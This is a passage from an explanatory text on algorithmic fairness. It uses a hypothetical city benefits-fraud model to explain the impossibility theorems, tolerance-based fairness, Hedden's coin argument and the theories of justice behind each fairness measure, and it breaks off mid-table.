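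Individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly, can also conflict with statistical parity. To bring both flag rates to 35 percent, the city would probably have to use a higher threshold for group A than for group B, say 0.8 and 0.5. If two claimants had the same job and income and both scored 0.65, the city would then flag only the one in group B. If the measure of similarity counts these two as alike, d(x, y) is zero and individual fairness requires the city to treat them identically.

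Whether this conflict arises depends on how the city defines similarity. If officials have scrutinised group A more heavily for years, its members' files may contain more warning signs than group B's for the same conduct. A definition that corrected for this might treat a score of 0.65 in group A as equivalent to a lower score in group B, and the different thresholds could then be consistent with individual fairness.

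### Why risk scores face the same conflict

Choosing a better threshold cannot remove the conflict either, because it is already present in the scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions, stated here for the city's model:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that 70 percent of the people in A who score 0.7 warrant investigation, and likewise in B. This is slightly stricter than requiring each score to mean the same in both groups, because it must also equal the actual frequency.
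- Honest claimants have the same average score in both groups.
- Claimants who warrant investigation have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The theorem's proof is short enough to check with the city's figures.

If 100 people score 0.7, their scores add up to 70, and calibration means that 70 of them warrant investigation. The same holds at every score, so the scores in each group must add up to the number of its members who warrant investigation. That number is 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B, so the average score is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. A calibrated score therefore cannot have the same average in groups with different base rates.

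Now let x be the average score of honest claimants and y the average score of the others, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Adding up the scores gives

Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200.

These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every honest claimant must score 0 and everyone else must score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many values of x and y would satisfy both.

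Neither exception helps the city much, because its base rates differ and nobody can predict fraud perfectly. Even when base rates are equal, the easiest way to meet all three conditions is to give everyone the same score, which doesn't help investigators choose which claims to check. Yes-or-no flags allow a slightly more realistic exception. *FACT* (2020) restates Chouldechova's result and shows that a model with equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups must either make no false positives or be used on groups with equal base rates. A cautious city could flag only claims with conclusive evidence, such as a payslip for income the claimant never declared. Such a model would miss most fraud, but it could pass all three tests if it missed the same proportion of fraud in each group.

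### What the theorems do not show

The theorems rule out exact equality on several measures at once, but improving one measure doesn't have to make another worse. If the city obtained better income data and raised precision from 80 to 90 percent in both groups, with detection still at 80 percent, the false positive rates would fall from 20 to 8.9 percent in group A and from 5 to 2.2 percent in group B. Precision and detection would still be equal across the groups, the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 15 points to less than 7, and the city would investigate 78 fewer honest people. The false positive rate in A would still be four times the rate in B, as the equation requires.

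The theorems also don't show that the gap in any particular system is unavoidable. An organisation might cite them to defend a gap that comes mostly from a poor model. The auditor can test this defence by putting the organisation's figures into Chouldechova's equation and asking which combinations of precision, detection rate and false positive rate the organisation tried to reach.

The proofs also give the city no reason to prefer human caseworkers. They apply no matter how decisions are made, so caseworkers who select claims by judgment face the same limits, and probably keep fewer records that would reveal them.

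Fazelpour (2024) argues more broadly in *Disciplining deliberation* that a conflict between formulas does not necessarily mean a conflict between values, with the trade-off between accuracy and fairness as a main example. A formula matters only if it captures something people care about. If a model predicts the wrong target, a change that lowers its measured accuracy can make decisions both fairer and more accurate. Training the hospital algorithm on illness instead of cost is one example. The objection is weaker against the conflict between error rates and precision, because that conflict exists even when the target is right.

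### How much approximate equality helps

Few auditors would fail a model over a gap of half a percentage point, so in practice they need to know how close to equality a model can come. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem does not specify how small the difference in base rates or the prediction error must be for a given tolerance.

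*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a more usable bound, in which the permitted error grows in proportion to the tolerances. For a calibrated score, it implies that

difference in base rates × average error of the score ≤ the largest gap in average scores,

where the gap is between groups, among honest claimants or among the others, and the error is the distance between a person's score and the truth (0 or 1). The city's base rates differ by 0.3. If it will tolerate gaps of 0.05, the score's average error can be at most about 0.17 in each group. Suppose the city's model gave every flagged person a score of 0.8 and everyone else in group A a score of 0.2, which would be calibrated. Its average error in group A would be 0.32, so the city would need a far more accurate model or a looser tolerance.

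Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) report the most optimistic results in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They allowed precision, false positive rates and false negative rates to differ between groups by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentage points, and counted the combinations that were still possible. Using steps of one percentage point, they found 3,640 combinations under exact equality, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. These totals depend on the step size, but comparing them is still informative. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points.

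The city's base rates are 30 points apart, and a tolerance of 5 points is out of reach if precision and detection stay around 80 percent. A tolerance of 8 points is just possible. Suppose the city raised the threshold slightly for group A and lowered it for group B, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 380 | 168 |
| Wrong flags | 72 | 53 |
| Precision | 84% | 76% |
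| Detection rate | 76% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 7% |

Each measure would now differ by about 8 points between the groups. The model would make 277 mistakes in total, compared with 280 before, so its overall accuracy would be about the same. The city would find 12 fewer bad claims, and 13 more honest people in group B would face an investigation, while 28 fewer in group A would. This result is arithmetically possible, but the city would have to test whether its data can produce it.

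Bell and colleagues then looked for such solutions in five real datasets on Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and US census responses. They tried 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a way of grouping people. In 29 of them, at least one list size could meet all three fairness limits while keeping precision at its assumed level, which was at most 70 percent. Low base rates made this harder. For a German exam, with base rates of 27 percent among rural pupils and 9 percent among urban pupils, no list size worked. For long commutes in New York, the rates differed slightly more across racial groups but were all closer to 50 percent, and lists covering 5 to 55 percent of people worked.

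The experiment is seriously limited because Bell and colleagues selected people whose outcomes they already knew. It shows that a fair list exists, but not that anyone could find it in advance, and they acknowledge that training a model to find such lists remains an open problem. Their result therefore gives organisations a reason not to give up early, but it is weaker evidence that they can pass all three tests.

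A tolerance measured in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference between groups. Bell and colleagues found that short lists make approximate fairness easier, which they attribute to the higher precision of short lists. But when a model flags very few people, the false positive rates are tiny in every group, so the gap is tiny too. If 2 percent of honest claimants in group A and 0.5 percent in group B faced investigation, the gap would be within even the 2-point tolerance, but the risk would be four times as high in A. This is another reason for an auditor to publish the counts.

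Whoever sets an audit's tolerance can also decide its result. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* uses the COMPAS data to show that the same gap in precision leads to different conclusions under different tolerances. Auditors therefore have good reason to fix the tolerance before calculating the results.

### What happened when agencies tried it

Some earlier evidence comes from models for real public programmes. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four settings:

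- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in a Kansas county
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 pupils most likely to drop out of school in part of El Salvador
- help for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their target on a US crowdfunding site.

The original models detected need much better in some groups than in others. In the Kansas programme, for instance, the detection rate was about 50 percent higher for white people than for others. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group to equalize detection rates, kept the total number of people selected the same, and tested the result on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, while precision changed by less than 1 percentage point in every setting.

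This is strong evidence that a fairer model need not be noticeably less accurate. But it is little help in judging how fairness measures conflict, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only detection rates and measured precision across the whole list, without requiring it to be equal between groups. All four programmes offered help to a limited number of people. The researchers suspect that the adjustment reduced precision so little because the lists were short, and people just above and just below a high threshold are about equally likely to need help. A city that flags a third of its claimants could lose more precision. Separate thresholds are also open to the objection from individual fairness that two people with the same score can receive different treatment.

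### Sorting the conflict before choosing a remedy

Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict. In a true dilemma, the values themselves are incompatible, so someone has to give up part of one. In a dilemma in practice, the conflict comes from limits in current knowledge, tools or resources. In a false dilemma, people have overlooked another option or are working to a deadline that isn't binding. Whittlestone and colleagues treat some conflicts between definitions of fairness as fundamental and note that a real case may combine all three kinds.

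The city's case combines several kinds of dilemma. With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, no realistic model can have both exactly equal precision and equal error rates, which is a true dilemma. The size of the gap is partly a dilemma in practice, because better data would reduce it. If officials say they must either accept a false positive rate of 20 percent in group A or stop looking for fraud, they are presenting a false dilemma. An auditor can separate these parts by trying the available remedies and measuring how much of the conflict remains.

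The auditor should first check whether the difference in base rates is real. If random checks showed that 25 percent of claims in group A warranted investigation, not 50 percent, equal precision and detection of 80 percent would produce false positive rates of 6.7 and 5 percent, and the dispute would mostly disappear. Correcting the labels can also reveal a hidden disparity. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines how undetected reoffending could change the COMPAS results, including a scenario in which white defendants actually reoffended as often as the records show for Black defendants. Some white defendants who appear to be false positives would then be true positives, so the tool's precision for white defendants could be higher than it looks, and the equal precision the company relied on might not be real.

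More informative data also helps when the base rates are right, as the improvement from 80 to 90 percent precision showed, but the city may have to collect more private information about everyone who claims benefits. Sometimes the city can change the base rate itself. If many people in group A make mistakes because a form is available in only one language, translating it would prevent errors that the city now uses the model to help punish.

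Developers can usually build many models with almost the same overall accuracy, and Fazelpour points out that these models may differ considerably in fairness. A developer who trains only one model doesn't know whether an equally accurate one would be fairer. The auditor should ask for the results of alternative models, including those with different inputs and thresholds. In the table above, moving the thresholds cut the gap in false positive rates from 15 to 8 points without increasing total errors. Trying alternatives cannot remove the limit set by Chouldechova's equation, but most systems can probably be made fairer before they reach it.

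A related proposal lets the model refer difficult cases to a person. The city's model could decide only 500 of the claims in group A, chosen so that 100 of them warrant investigation. Both groups would then have a base rate of 20 percent among the claims the model handles, and it could in principle pass every test on them. But caseworkers would receive the other 500 claims, all from group A, of which 400 warrant investigation. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* explains that the theorem still applies to the whole process. An auditor who tested only the model would miss the conflict that remains when the caseworkers' claims are included.

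A milder consequence for the people flagged can reduce the harm from unequal false positive rates. Chouldechova quantified this harm for a simple sentencing rule that gives people labelled high risk a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between groups equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty. By the same reasoning, if an investigation takes ten hours of a claimant's time, honest people in group A lose two hours on average and those in group B lose half an hour. If the city began with a letter that took one hour to answer, the averages would be 12 minutes and 3 minutes. The ratio would be the same, but the difference would fall from 90 minutes to 9.

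The city could go further and use the flag to offer help, such as a call from an adviser who corrects mistakes before they become debts. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* suggests that people may find unequal error rates less objectionable when the consequence is support. The most important errors would then be failures to flag people who need help. Rodolfa and colleagues chose to equalise detection rates for this reason. However, the city would have to ensure that these offers don't lead to home searches, because otherwise the flag would still start an investigation.

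**Delay.** Whittlestone and colleagues list holding back a technology as an option when better methods might reduce the conflict, and describe it as a choice between present and future benefits. A city can also combine the two, for example by running the model on past claims while it collects a random sample. Delay makes most sense when the extra time has a stated purpose. It will not resolve a true dilemma, and the existing selection process continues during the delay, so the auditor should measure how caseworkers treat the two groups before anyone assumes that waiting is fairer.

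Some critics reject prediction entirely in certain settings. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that criminal justice should punish people for what they have done, not for what they are likely to do. Opponents of risk scores in Philadelphia's bail system cited the conflict between fairness measures in a brief to Pennsylvania's Supreme Court. A city can also decide not to deploy a model because no available version is acceptable, as Amsterdam eventually did.

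Without the score, the city would still have to choose whom to investigate. If it drew 35 percent of each group by lottery, flag rates and error rates would be equal across groups, and no score would put anyone under suspicion. On average, however, it would investigate 455 honest people instead of 140 and find 245 bad claims instead of 560. Acting only on specific evidence, such as a mismatch with tax records, would probably spare many more honest people, but that evidence may be easier to find for one group. Tax records show steady wages but usually not cash payments, so a city that relied on them would mostly catch people with formal jobs.

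## Identifying the idea of justice behind each measure

Once auditors know which measures conflict, they still have to find out which one matters most in the system. Each measure implies a view about what justifies treating two people differently. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided fairness and justice into a constant part, "treat like cases alike", and a varying criterion for deciding when cases are alike. Fairness measures share the constant part but use different criteria. Auditors can therefore ask which people a measure compares and what would have to be true for that comparison to be right.

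| Measure | People it compares | It deserves priority if |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (statistical parity) | Everyone in each group | No difference between the groups justifies investigating one more often |
| Precision and calibration | People with the same flag or score | The strength of the evidence is what justifies an investigation |
| False positive rate | Honest claimants | Honesty should protect people equally well in both groups |
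| Detection rate | People whose claims warrant investigation | The city should be equally likely to catch a bad claim in either group |
| False positive share | Everyone in each group | Wrongful investigations harm a group as a whole, for example by making all its members look suspect |
| Individual fairness | Claimants who are similar for this purpose | The city can say what makes two claims similar and has reliable records of it |
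| Counterfactual fairness | A claimant and her hypothetical self in the other group | Group membership should make no difference, even indirectly through a job or address |

Officials can accept or reject the statements in the last column without knowing any statistics. For example, someone who defends the city's model because its precision is equal across groups is claiming that good enough evidence justifies an investigation, and that honest claimants in group A have no complaint about facing four times the risk of investigation that those in group B face. Some officials will accept this, and others won't have noticed that they were claiming it. The auditor should also ask for a reason beyond correlation to treat an attribute as relevant, because data analysis can make almost any attribute look relevant.

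### Two assumptions about the data

Some of these conditions depend on how far the city can trust its records. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision ought to depend on from the ones an organisation can observe. A college may want to admit students who persevere, but it sees only exam results and survey answers. Similarly, the city has only its files to judge who is misreporting income.

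Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions people make about the gap between the records and people's real differences. Under "what you see is what you get", the records closely reflect those differences. Under "we're all equal", the groups are nearly the same in the respect that should matter, and any large difference in the records has some other cause.

They proved that these assumptions support different rules. If the records are accurate, a rule that treats similar records similarly also treats similar people similarly, which is individual fairness. Forcing the groups to have equal results would then be unfair. If the groups are equal but the records are distorted, treating similar records similarly carries the distortion into the decisions. Statistical parity avoids this by giving both groups the same pattern of decisions. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*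 (2018) gives the example of a model trained on biased arrest records, which could lead to longer sentences for a group that reoffends no more often than another.

Friedler and colleagues also proved that no yes-or-no decision can be strictly fair to individuals, even with accurate records, because two nearly identical people on opposite sides of the threshold will receive different decisions. An auditor who applies individual fairness to flags should therefore expect some violations and look for those far from the threshold.

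Often neither assumption is quite right. Suppose random checks showed that 35 percent of claims in group A warranted investigation, compared with 50 percent in the records, and that the 20 percent for group B was correct. If the city trusted its records, it would investigate group A too often. But if it flagged 27.5 percent of each group, it would flag 275 people in group B. Only 200 claims in that group warrant investigation, so at least 75 of those people would be honest. Friedler and colleagues regard this as discrimination against the group that really does better.

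"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim. On this reading, the groups may really differ, but for reasons outside people's control, so the city should treat them as if they were equal. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but random checks can refute only the factual claim that the groups are equal.

Friedler and colleagues take this reading partly from the economist John Roemer, who argued that people should answer for their effort and choices but not for bad luck or the circumstances of their birth. He thought people disagree mainly about when in a person's life society should stop equalizing opportunity. One college may want the applicants with the highest achievement today, while another wants those with the most potential at birth. The two could agree that an exam measures current achievement accurately and still disagree about whether to use it.

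*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) points out that someone who trusts the data could choose either individual fairness or calibration, a group measure that allows the groups to have different results when their recorded base rates differ. Whether people trust the data therefore doesn't determine whether they must choose individual fairness or a group measure.

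The two assumptions help the city decide about statistical parity, but they don't settle its original dispute. Precision, calibration, detection rates and false positive rates all use recorded outcomes, so an auditter who distrusts the records has reason to doubt all of them. An auditor who trusts the records must still decide whether it matters more that flags are equally reliable for each group or that honest people in each group are equally unlikely to be flagged.

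### What theories of justice imply for the city

Theories of justice offer reasons for such a choice, but philosophers developed most of them for whole societies, so applying them to a fraud model takes some interpretation. To make the comparison easier, suppose that people in group A are poorer on average than people in group B.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) sets out principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements. One of them, fair equality of opportunity, requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The principle concerns positions people compete for, so it applies to fraud investigations only by analogy. If honesty takes the place of talent, honest people in both groups should have the same chance of avoiding investigation,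 which supports equal false positive rates.

Computer scientists have drawn a similar analogy, but the auditor should be careful with their terms. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues called equal detection rates "equal opportunity". They had in mind cases such as lending, where a positive prediction benefits the person. In fraud detection, people benefit from not being flagged, so the equivalent is an equal false positive rate. The analogy also doesn't determine how high that rate should be, since 5 percent in both groups satisfies it as well as 20 percent in both groups.

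Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. It gives the city no reason to equalise false positive rates at 20 percent, since nobody in group A would gain. It might permit the present gap if the recovered money paid for better benefits for the poorest residents. Rawls identified the least advantaged by their share of goods such as income, so a poor claimant in group B has the same priority as a poor claimant in group A. The principle therefore doesn't require equality between the groups on any of the measures.

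**Priority to the worst off.** In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit described a less absolute view, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but equality has no value in itself. Suppose a new threshold would spare 20 honest people in group A from investigation but lead the city to investigate 30 more in group B. Wrongful investigations would rise by 10. But if harm to the poorer claimants in group A counted double, the change would prevent 40 units of harm and cause 30, so the city should make it. At a weight of one and a half, the harm prevented would equal the harm caused.

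Parfit didn't say how much extra weight harms to worse-off people should get. None of the usual measures expresses his priority view, because they test whether two groups have equal results, while the view depends on how much harm each person suffers and how badly off that person already is. An auditor would have to supplement the measures with a weighted count of harms.

**Luck egalitarianism.** Luck egalitarians, among them G. A. Cohen and, broadly, Roemer, object to inequalities that reflect bad luck rather than people's choices, so they would ask why the base rates differ. Suppose that 300 of the 500 bad claims in group A are honest mistakes caused by a form in a language the claimants read poorly, and that all the other bad claims are deliberate. Then 200 people in each group chose to cheat. If the city predicted deliberate fraud and helped the people who made honest mistakes correct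 their forms, both base rates would be 20 percent, and the measures would no longer have to conflict.

Luck egalitarians would also object that an honest person in group A is more likely to be flagged because of what other people in the group have done, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates. Their view is less helpful where choice and circumstance mix, as when someone hides a small income because the benefit doesn't cover the rent. The objection may also be too broad, because an honest claimant who is flagged has bad luck in either group, so a consistent luck egalitarian would object to every false positive and not only to the gap between groups.

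**Nozick.** In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they acquire justly and to what others with a just title freely transfer to them, and that past violations of these principles call for rectification. Whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about, whatever its pattern. A follower of Nozick would therefore not accept an equal flag rate or an equal error rate as a requirement of justice, and would probably object first to the taxes that fund the benefits.

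Nozick thought that people may resist an unreliable or unfair procedure for establishing their guilt. This suggests a concern with the quality of the evidence against each claimant, and precision is the closest measure of that. But if group A is poor because of past injustice, Nozick's principle of rectification applies, and he left its details open. He tentatively suggested, as a rough rule of thumb, organising society so that its worst-off group does as well as possible, which is close to Rawls's difference principle. The entitlement theory could therefore support very different treatment of group A depending on the group's history, which the city's files don't contain.

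**Relational equality.** Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals, not to compensate them for bad luck. Zhang (2022) uses this idea in *Affirmative Algorithms* to criticise the standard fairness measures. Zhang argues that most of them equalise some form of accuracy, that accuracy is hard to measure, and that equalising it would not be enough for equal justice anyway. For example, a city could have identical error rates for two groups and still search the homes of only one of them.

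A relational egalitarian would examine how investigations are conducted, including whether officials presume guilt and whether claimants can respond. Among the measures, the flag rate and the false positive share seem most relevant, because frequent investigations can lead officials and neighbours to treat everyone in group A as a suspect. But the theory doesn't specify how large a gap is compatible with equal standing, or how much undetected fraud the city should accept to reduce the gap.

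### Disagreement when everyone knows the facts

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave an example of this kind of disagreement in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Three children want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Nobody disputes these facts. A utilitarian would probably give the flute to Anne, who would enjoy it most, while an economic egalitarian would favour Bob and a libertarian would favour Carla. Sen thought that each child has a serious argument and that there may be no impartial way to choose between them that everyone would accept.

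The city could end up in the same position. Officials and claimants might agree about every count, base rate and cause but still disagree about whether equally strong evidence or equal protection for honest people matters most. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, similarly argues that some conflicts between separate values, such as accuracy and transparency, have no resolution. Petersen adds that ranking the values or reducing them all to one would work better in theory, but not in real decisions.

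Sen argued that people can agree that one option is worse than another without agreeing on what a perfectly just arrangement would be. Hardly anyone, for instance, would choose to equalise false positive rates at 20 percent. An auditor can use such agreement to shorten the list of options before anyone has to choose a theory of justice.

### The coin argument

Each measure so far has seemed to capture something that matters for fairness, at least on some theory, but the philosopher Brian Hedden denies this for nearly all of them in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). A perfectly fair algorithm cannot fail a measure that fairness requires, so Hedden describes an algorithm that seems perfectly fair and checks which measures it fails.

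Each person receives a weighted coin at random and then goes, again at random, to room A or room B. Every coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant information, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well.

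Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the share of coins landing heads in each group exactly matches the label. Then 9 of the 12 coins and 1 of the 8 land heads in room A. In room B, 6 of the coins labelled 0.6 and 4 of those labelled 0.4 land heads. The base rate is therefore 50 percent in both rooms.

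| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads (flag rate) | 60% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| All errors, as a share of the room | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden considers eleven measures, and the algorithm passes only calibration. At every score, the share of people who get heads equals the score, so three quarters of the people who score 0.75 get heads. Hedden concludes that the other ten measures are not requirements of fairness.

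The algorithm does worse in room B because the coins there are close to even, so their results are harder to predict. This is not caused by the difference in base rates that the impossibility theorems depend on. The same could happen in the city if one group's files contained more borderline cases.

Hedden also offers a reason to care about calibration. Without it, officials would have to read the same score differently depending on a person's group. He says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary and probably not sufficient.

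He also allows that a gap in any of the other measures may be evidence of unfairness, for example because the model has a hidden reliance on group membership. This matters more to an auditor than his main conclusion. A gap in false positive rates would be a reason to look for a cause, but not proof that the model is unfair. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

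### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the coin example uses an unusual kind of prediction. Someone could have found the number on a coin's label by tossing that coin many times. Nobody can repeatedly release the same defendant to see how often he reoffends. Tools like COMPAS instead estimate a person's risk from the behaviour of other people who resemble him.

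Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. Suppose a car insurer can set Anna's premium from her own driving record or from the accidents of other people her age. Using other people's accidents makes her pay for what they did, which seems to violate a duty to treat people as individuals. The duty can give way to stronger reasons, as when a doctor in an emergency uses statistics about similar patients to save a life. But if judging people by others' behaviour needs a justification, part of it might be that errors do not harm one group disproportionately, and equalised odds might ensure this. Viganò and colleagues argue only that the coin example cannot rule out any of the measures for ordinary predictions, and they don't claim to know which one fairness requires.

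Their objection points to a real gap, but Hedden partly anticipates it. In another version, people have ordinary features and the algorithm predicts something like loan default. Hedden assigns them to rooms at random and finds that the measures can still fail. The scores in that version could come from other people's data, yet no one is treated unfairly because of their room.

The more important difference is probably that randomly assigned rooms have no history, whereas officials may have scrutinised group A for years and shaped both its members' circumstances and their files. Hedden admits that race and gender differ from rooms in this way, but replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a measure isn't always necessary. This is true, but an auditor needs to know what is necessary for this model and these groups. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that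 conclusions from such examples don't generalise, and that violating calibration itself is unfair only in some cases.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) questions the special status of calibration more directly. It disputes the idea that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 people in group A, 50 women and 50 men, score 0.8, and 80 of their claims warrant investigation. The score is calibrated for the group, but those 80 claims could come from 45 of the women and 35 of the men. The same score would then mean a 90 percent chance for a woman and a 70 percent chance for a man. An auditor who reports that a model is calibrated should therefore say for which groups.

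### Error rates and base rates after the coin argument

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends comparing error rates without claiming that fairness requires them to be equal. She argues that precision and calibration concern what to believe about a person, while fairness is usually about what to do. In one example, a doctor thinks it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies, but recommends treatment anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. The decision depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, as well as on the probability of infection.

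Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which suggests how a system balances the two kinds of error. In the city's model, both rates are 20 percent in group A, so the ratio is 1. In group B, the false positive rate is 5 percent and the false negative rate is 20 percent, so the ratio is a quarter. Relative to how often it misses fraud, the model flags honest people much more often in group A than in group B. Hellman would treat this difference as a sign that the data may be biased or that the model may be compounding an earlier injustice.

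This sign can also appear without bias, though, as it does with the coin algorithm, which has a ratio of 3 in room A and 1 in room B. In the city's model, the difference in base rates alone produces the gap when precision and detection are equal. Hellman's comparison is most useful as a reason to check the labels and the history of the data. Her preferred remedy is a more accurate model, even if that means using traits such as race to work out which information is predictive for whom. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending for one racial group but not for another.

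Base-rate tracking, proposed by the philosopher Benjamin Eva in 2022, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. It catches a problem missed by the looser form of calibration, which doesn't require scores to match actual frequencies. Suppose that 60 percent of people who score 0.9 and 40 percent of people who score 0.1 warrant investigation, whichever group they belong to. If nine tenths of group A and one tenth of group B score 0.9, and everyone else scores 0.1, the average scores are 0.82 and 0.18, a gap of 0.64. The base rates are 0.58 and 0.42, a gap of only 0.16.

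*Reevaluating COMPAS* measured the tool's departure from base-rate tracking in four ways and found significant deviations. The coin algorithm passes Eva's test, since the average score and the base rate are 0.5 in both rooms, so Hedden's example gives no reason to reject the test. But *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proved that base-rate tracking, though strictly weaker than calibration, still conflicts with equalised odds in all but trivial cases.

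### Moving the conflict from the prediction to the decision

Several of these replies separate a prediction from the decision someone makes with it. *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) builds a framework on this distinction, which resembles Kuppler and colleagues' distinction between fairness and justice. In Beigang's version, a fair prediction has no systematic errors against a group, and the principle for a fair allocation may differ from one good to another.

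The bank in Kuppler and colleagues' example combined a just lending rule with biased predictions. Beigang describes the opposite case, in which a company correctly predicts that the children of long-serving employees will be more productive and prefers to hire them. Applicants from non-Christian families, many of whom are children of recent immigrants, rarely have a parent at the company. On a Rawlsian view, the jobs go to the wrong people, because talent and diligence should decide who gets them.

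An auditor can use Beigang's method of assessing an allocation as if every prediction were correct. If the city's model were perfect, it would flag 500 people in group A, 200 in group B and nobody who was honest. Someone who considers that result just objects only to the real model's errors. If the result still seems unjust to someone, they object to the target, the consequences or the conditions that produced the base rates, and making the model more accurate will not resolve their objection.

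The test doesn't settle what to do about errors, where precision and false positive rates conflict. Beigang mentions equalised odds and calibration as possible tests for biased predictions but doesn't choose between them. Others disagree about whether a prediction can be unfair before someone acts on it. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* argues that fairness concerns the effects of decisions on people's lives, while *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues that predictions are subject to their own standard of justice, for which engineers are responsible.

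Suppose the city accepts Hedden's conclusion and asks only that its scores be calibrated. The theorems then no longer show that its predictions must be unfair, because equal error rates are not something fair predictions have to provide. In that sense the argument dissolves the conflict. But the city must still choose a threshold. Let b be the value of flagging a bad claim, h the harm of flagging an honest person, and p a claimant's calibrated score. Flagging does more good than harm when

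p × b > (1 − p) × h, which means p > h / (b + h).

If b and h are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the city counts harm to group A's poorer claimants double, as a believer in priority might, group A's threshold rises to 0.67 and B's stays at 0.5. Fewer honest people in group A would then face investigation. But the same values would still conflict, even with the scores unchanged, because the city would treat two claimants who both score 0.6 differently, and precision would probably no longer be equal.

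The coin argument therefore mostly moves the conflict from the prediction to the decision. Hedden would accept much of this. He says that when using a fair algorithm has bad effects, there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon it, but he would rather correct those effects elsewhere if possible. He compares this to a congestion charge that burdens poorer drivers most. A government can keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners instead of making the charge more complicated. A national government could respond similarly to the fraud model, but a city welfare office usually can't change the tax system. It can control the threshold, the form and what happens after a flag.

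Moving the conflict also changes who has to answer for it. The developer can show that the scores are calibrated, but only the city can explain why an honest claimant in group A should face a 20 percent chance of investigation. An auditor should ask the officials who set the threshold to explain this, and should not accept calibrated scores as the answer.

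## Separating what data can settle from what needs a political decision

Data can settle much about a threshold but not the whole choice, though officials may tell an auditor that the data determined it. Suppose the city considers raising the threshold for group A, which would cut wrong flags in that group from 100 to 50 and correct flags from 400 to 350.

| | Group A, present threshold | Group A, higher threshold | Group B, unchanged |
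|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 400 | 350 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The model would make 200 mistakes in group A at either threshold, so the city can't choose between them on accuracy. With the higher threshold, the city would investigate 50 fewer honest people and miss 50 more bad claims. It can test those forecasts, but whether avoiding one wrongful investigation is worth missing one bad claim is a judgement that more claims data would not settle.

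Data can still make the judgement more precise. Suppose a missed bad claim costs the city €1,200 and an investigation costs €200 in staff time. Raising the threshold would cost the city €60,000 on the 50 missed claims and save €20,000 on 100 fewer investigations, for a net cost of €40,000, or €800 for each honest person spared. Officials then have to decide whether sparing an honest person ten hours of investigation is worth €800. An official who would pay €1,000 should favour the higher threshold, even if a colleague who agrees on every figure would pay only €500 and should oppose it.

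Most of the questions in the city's case divide in a similar way.

| What data can answer | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|
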